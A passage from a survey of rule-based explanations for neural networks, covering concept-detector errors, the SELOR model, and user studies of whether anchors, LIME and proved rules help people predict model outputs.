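Concepts that the rule leaves out can also affect the prediction. In the entropy method, a concept with a score of 0.4 doesn't appear in the rule, but the network still receives 40% of its value.

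A solver could check such rules because the part of the entropy-based model that follows the concepts is small. For the bird data, it has only ten hidden units per species, about as many as in the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018. The proof would have to cover all concept values from 0.5 to 1, not just 0 and 1. More recent work, such as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, applies the formal definitions to concepts.

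*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) builds the missing conditions into the model as probabilities. A unit that computes "and" has a bias equal to the probability that all necessary unrecorded concepts are present, given that the recorded ones are. A blackbird rule with a bias of 0.95 explicitly allows for exceptions, but this number is learned from data and is not a guarantee.

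### When the concept detector is wrong

CUB has about 59 photos of each species. A pixel rule for one photo of a yellow-headed blackbird covers that photo and almost certainly none of the others. The rule "yellow forehead and black primary colour" could cover most of them, but whether it covers a given photo depends on who or what identifies the concepts. In the following invented cases, the second network always follows the rule, and only the concept detector makes mistakes.

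| Photo | Pixel rule applies | Concept rule applies, according to a person | Concept rule applies, according to the detector | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original | yes | yes | yes | yellow-headed blackbird |
| the same bird, facing the other way | no | yes | yes | yellow-headed blackbird |
| the same species in deep shade | no | yes | no, it misses the yellow | another species |
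| a crow behind a yellow leaf | no | no | yes, it takes the leaf for a forehead | yellow-headed blackbird |

If the detector's output determines which photos the rule covers, the rule has no exceptions here and correctly describes how the network gets from its concepts to the species, even for the crow. If a person judges the photos instead, the bird in the shade is a counterexample, and the rule can't explain the prediction for the crow. A test that uses the detector's output will therefore overstate how useful the rule is to someone looking at photos. Detector errors also add up over several conditions. If the detector gets each concept right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all four conditions of a longer rule right only 81% of the time.

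The concept labels make this worse. The original labels were noisy, so both papers give every photo of a species the same labels, and count an attribute as present if at least half of the species' photos have it. Female yellow-headed blackbirds are mostly brown, but in training they get the label "black primary colour" if most photos of the species do. The detector can therefore learn to recognize the species and then output its usual attributes, in which case "yellow forehead" no longer means that the forehead in the photo is yellow.

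### Models that choose their own rule

For text, conditions can often avoid detectors altogether. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, use conditions like "'awesome' appears at least twice", which anyone can check and which don't depend on word order. Their system, SELOR, replaces the last layer of a network with a generator that picks a rule. The generator can only use conditions that are true of the input. SELOR then predicts the class from the rule alone, using an estimate of how often training samples that meet the conditions have each label:

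confidence = (ny + β) / (n + Kβ)

Here n is the number of training samples that meet the conditions, ny is how many of them have the class, K is the number of classes, and β is a constant that the system learns. With two classes and β = 1, a rule that is right for 90 of 100 samples gets a confidence of 0.89. A rule that is right for its only sample gets 0.67 instead of 1, so a narrow rule can't get full confidence by luck.

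Counting the matching samples for every possible rule would take too long, so SELOR counts them for some rules and trains another network to predict the figures for the rest. The confidence it reports for a rule may therefore be that network's prediction. SELOR also estimates label accuracy on the training data, so its estimates may be too high, as RuleCOSI+'s were.

Logic-explained networks predict a class from concepts and then produce a rule that summarizes their behaviour but may be inaccurate. SELOR's predicted class depends only on its rule, so the prediction and the rule can't conflict in this way.

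But as with the treatment model DISCRET, an input can meet the conditions of one rule and still get a different rule from the generator. Suppose a review contains "awesome" twice and "refund" once. It meets the conditions of both "'awesome' at least twice, therefore positive" and "'refund' at least once, therefore negative", so the predicted class depends on which rule the generator chooses. The generator is an ordinary neural network that takes the whole review as input, and the rule it chooses does not explain why it did not choose the other.

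## Do rules help people predict a model on new inputs?

People can easily check whether a review contains "awesome" twice, but after reading a rule about that word, they may still mispredict the model's output on the next review. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They measure this in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained predictions and then predict the model's output for other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, people see one input with its prediction and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

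### A correct rule and a wrong prediction

A program that measures a rule's precision checks every condition and applies the rule only to inputs that meet them all. People do both less reliably. For example, the rule "income and savings, therefore approve" is proved for the loan network. Someone who thinks this means the network approves only applicants with income and savings will expect it to refuse an applicant with just a guarantor and property, but it approves. Someone else may learn the rule from (1, 1, 1, 0), see that the applicant (1, 1, 0, 1) has property and no guarantor, and not realize that the rule still applies.

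A person's score also depends on what they do when the rule doesn't apply. Over the 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, the results would be:

| When the rule doesn't apply, the person | Answers given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| says "I don't know" | 4 | 4 |
| guesses at random | 16 | 10 on average |
| predicts "refuse" | 16 | 13 |

Only the first person gives no wrong answers. The third person misunderstands the rule but gets the most answers right, because the network refuses nine of the 12 applicants the rule doesn't cover.

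Ribeiro and colleagues care most that people avoid wrong predictions. They define human precision as the share of a person's predictions that are correct, counting only inputs for which the person feels able to predict the model's output. They argue that people who are confident but often mistaken can hardly claim to understand the model.

### The 2018 study of anchors

The study tested this with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students first saw ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, and then a second. Before the first explanation and after each one, they predicted the model's output for ten new inputs. They answered only if they were very confident and otherwise chose "I don't know". The explanations were either anchors with one to five conditions or lists of up to five feature weights from LIME. Each student used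 one type for the Adult income data and the other for the recidivism data.

The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two images, with 20 questions before the explanations and 20 after. An anchor in this task can be a single word. In another example from the paper, which used a photo of a dog, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the system gave that answer even when asked about the floor.

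| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Adult, two | 90% | 87% | 79% | 62% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Recidivism, one | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Recidivism, two | 73% | 96% | 63% | 45% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
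| First image | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second image | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

With anchors, the students were faster in every row and had a precision of at least 93% in all but one. Without explanations, precision ranged from 55% on Adult to 83% on recidivism. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

The students with anchors also answered far fewer questions. But after one anchor, they answered a far larger share than the average anchor covered on held-out data (at most 11% of people for Adult and 7% for recidivism). They may have seen unusually broad anchors or combined the rule with what they had learned from the ten predictions.

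### If everyone had to answer

The option to say "I don't know" accounts for much of the anchors' advantage. Both tabular tasks have two classes, so we can estimate how the students would have done if they had tossed a coin whenever they were unsure:

| Task and number of explanations | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 54% | 66% | 72% |
| Adult, two | 54% | 81% | 73% |
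| Recidivism, one | 71% | 77% | 62% |
| Recidivism, two | 71% | 64% | 71% |

Scored this way, each method wins twice, and on the recidivism dataset anchors do no better than no explanation. The estimate is rough because real guesses would probably be right more often than a coin flip, and only about half of the 26 students used each method on each dataset.

Which score is better depends on the purpose. A loan officer who can look up the model's output in doubtful cases needs to know when a rule applies, and anchors did very well at this. Someone who has to anticipate every decision also needs coverage.

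### The controlled study of 2020

Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every question, so that narrow rules would have no advantage. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half of the time, because otherwise a participant could succeed by guessing the true label. They compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations of the same examples, which separates the effect of the explanations from that of the examples.

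The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about neural networks trained on the Adult data and on short excerpts from movie reviews. In the forward test, they studied 16 predictions, predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same 16 predictions with explanations, and then answered the same questions again. They couldn't look back at the examples while answering.

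Besides anchors and LIME, the study tested a "prototype" method, which shows a similar training example, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that changes the class. A fifth condition combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
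|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on tabular data and prototypes in the counterfactual test had statistically significant results. Even these two results are uncertain, because among 20 comparisons we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for anchors had margins of error of 8 to 10 points, so anchors may still help somewhat, but the study rules out an improvement in overall accuracy anywhere near as large as the 2018 gains in precision.

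The participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with explanations they rated highly, so the 2018 poll is weak evidence that anchors help.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

Memory may partly explain why the gain in the forward test was tiny. The students in 2018 had one or two anchors to apply, while those in 2020 had to remember what they had learned from 16 anchors, and some said this was difficult.

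*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured the effect of memory directly. Its 340 online participants predicted the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some participants saw rules as a decision tree that imitated the whole network, and others saw a list of weights. The explanation was visible for some questions and hidden for others.

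| Dataset | Rules visible | Rules hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the study's questions, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. Even with the rules in view, people scored 11 to 15 points below that because they didn't follow the rules exactly. In interviews for an earlier part of the project, students described forgetting which attribute came next or comparing a value with the wrong threshold.

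Hiding the weights made no significant difference. With the explanation hidden, people who had learned weights did better on wine than people who had learned rules, at 72.3%. With it visible, people did better on mushrooms with rules than with weights, where they reached 65.6%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data has more non-linear relationships and that its tree was slightly smaller. The better format therefore seems to depend on the data, which may explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights disagree.

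A tree gives an answer for every input, so these participants never had to decide whether a rule applied. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose this design because people tend to apply the same rules broadly instead of forming new ones for each case. If so, readers of an anchor or an abductive explanation are likely to apply it too widely.

### When an edit breaks the rule

A sufficient rule, even a short one, can't be used to predict the model's output on a counterfactual input where the rule no longer applies. In one example from Hase and Bansal, a network classified a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of that word, along with two other changes, so the anchor no longer applied. The prediction changed, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were correct.

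A proved rule has the same limit. "Income and savings, therefore approve" explains the approval of both (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), but without savings, the network would refuse only the first. Their contrastive explanations help people tell the two cases apart in a way the rule can't.

The same problem arises when language models explain their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question and wrote down their reasoning. The explanations could help when they stated a criterion that the model also applied, but they were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't address.

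### Shorter rules and broader conditions

People who search for abductive explanations assume that removing unnecessary conditions makes a rule more useful. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested a similar idea with 99 people. Participants learned to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with an explanation, then classified six new cases without an explanation. They could answer "I don't know".

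A logic program produced the explanations in four forms, one for each group. The first group saw the full explanation. For the second, the program removed details that made no difference among the cases in the study, such as spiky leaves if every flower had them. For the third, it merged values with the same effect, so "water" became "water or mud". The fourth group saw explanations with both changes.

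Merging values significantly improved accuracy, but removing details alone did not. People who got both changes answered faster than those who got the full explanation. Only 15 people got removal alone, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The full explanations were also fairly short, so there was little to gain from trimming them. Still, merged values resemble the conditions in inflated explanations, such as "a red, blue, green or black car", so the result suggests that widening a condition may help people more than deleting one.

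Participants were 82% accurate on new cases that belonged to the class and 70% accurate on those that didn't. They had seen explanations only for positive examples, and recognizing that a rule fails seems harder than recognizing that it holds.

### Deciding well is a different test

Some studies measure whether explanations improve people's own decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or rejected eight loan applications. One of six groups saw a random forest's prediction with an anchor, including the anchor's precision and coverage. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in the main analysis. In their comments, 12 people described the rules as useful and easy to understand, and 12 found them hard to understand or missed the reasoning behind them.

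This doesn't count against anchors as explanations of the model, because an anchor applies equally well to correct and mistaken predictions. The participants already knew the forest's predictions and had to judge whether they were right, and three of the eight were wrong.

### Would a proof make a difference to people?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 participants to use highlighted regions to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series. They varied the correctness of these explanations by making the regions overlap with the true reason by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some whose predictions were accurate described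 the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

If people respond to rules as they do to highlighted regions, replacing an anchor that is right 95% of the time with a proved rule may not noticeably improve their predictions. This inference is uncertain because highlighted regions are not rules, and their overlap is not the same as a rule's precision.

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people predict a neural network's outputs from rules that a solver has proved. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* cites the 2018 study to support the claim that sufficient explanations help people. However, the anchors in that study were not proved and had at most five conditions, far fewer than most proved rules for networks.

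Low coverage would be another problem. Suppose a participant sees one rule and then ten random new inputs. A rule with 3% coverage, the average for proved rules in Takemura and Inoue's forests for the Adult data, has a 74% chance of applying to none of them. At the anchors' 36% coverage, the chance is about 1%. Most participants with a proved rule could only guess or say "I don't know" on all ten inputs, so we would learn little about whether they understood the rule.

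Choosing rules that together cover many inputs would help. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, one random anchor for a recidivism model covered about 5% of people, while ten anchors chosen to cover as many people as possible covered about 50%. An experimenter could widen proved rules and then choose among them in the same way.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model concept-based explanations and measures how well it predicts the explained model's outputs. The resulting rankings of explanation methods were consistent across datasets and across the language models that made the predictions.

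A language model can get the answer without using the explanation. For example, it can judge the sentiment of a movie review by itself and will often agree with the classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns of this risk. It extends the experiments of Poché and colleagues, which included anonymized tasks designed to force the language model to rely on the explanations. The work covers feature weights, written justifications and concepts, but not rules.

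A language model might also apply rules better than people do. It can check a new input against each of 20 conditions, so it may not make the mistakes that people make with hidden or complicated rules. A high score would then show that the rules contain enough information to predict the network, but not that a person could use them.
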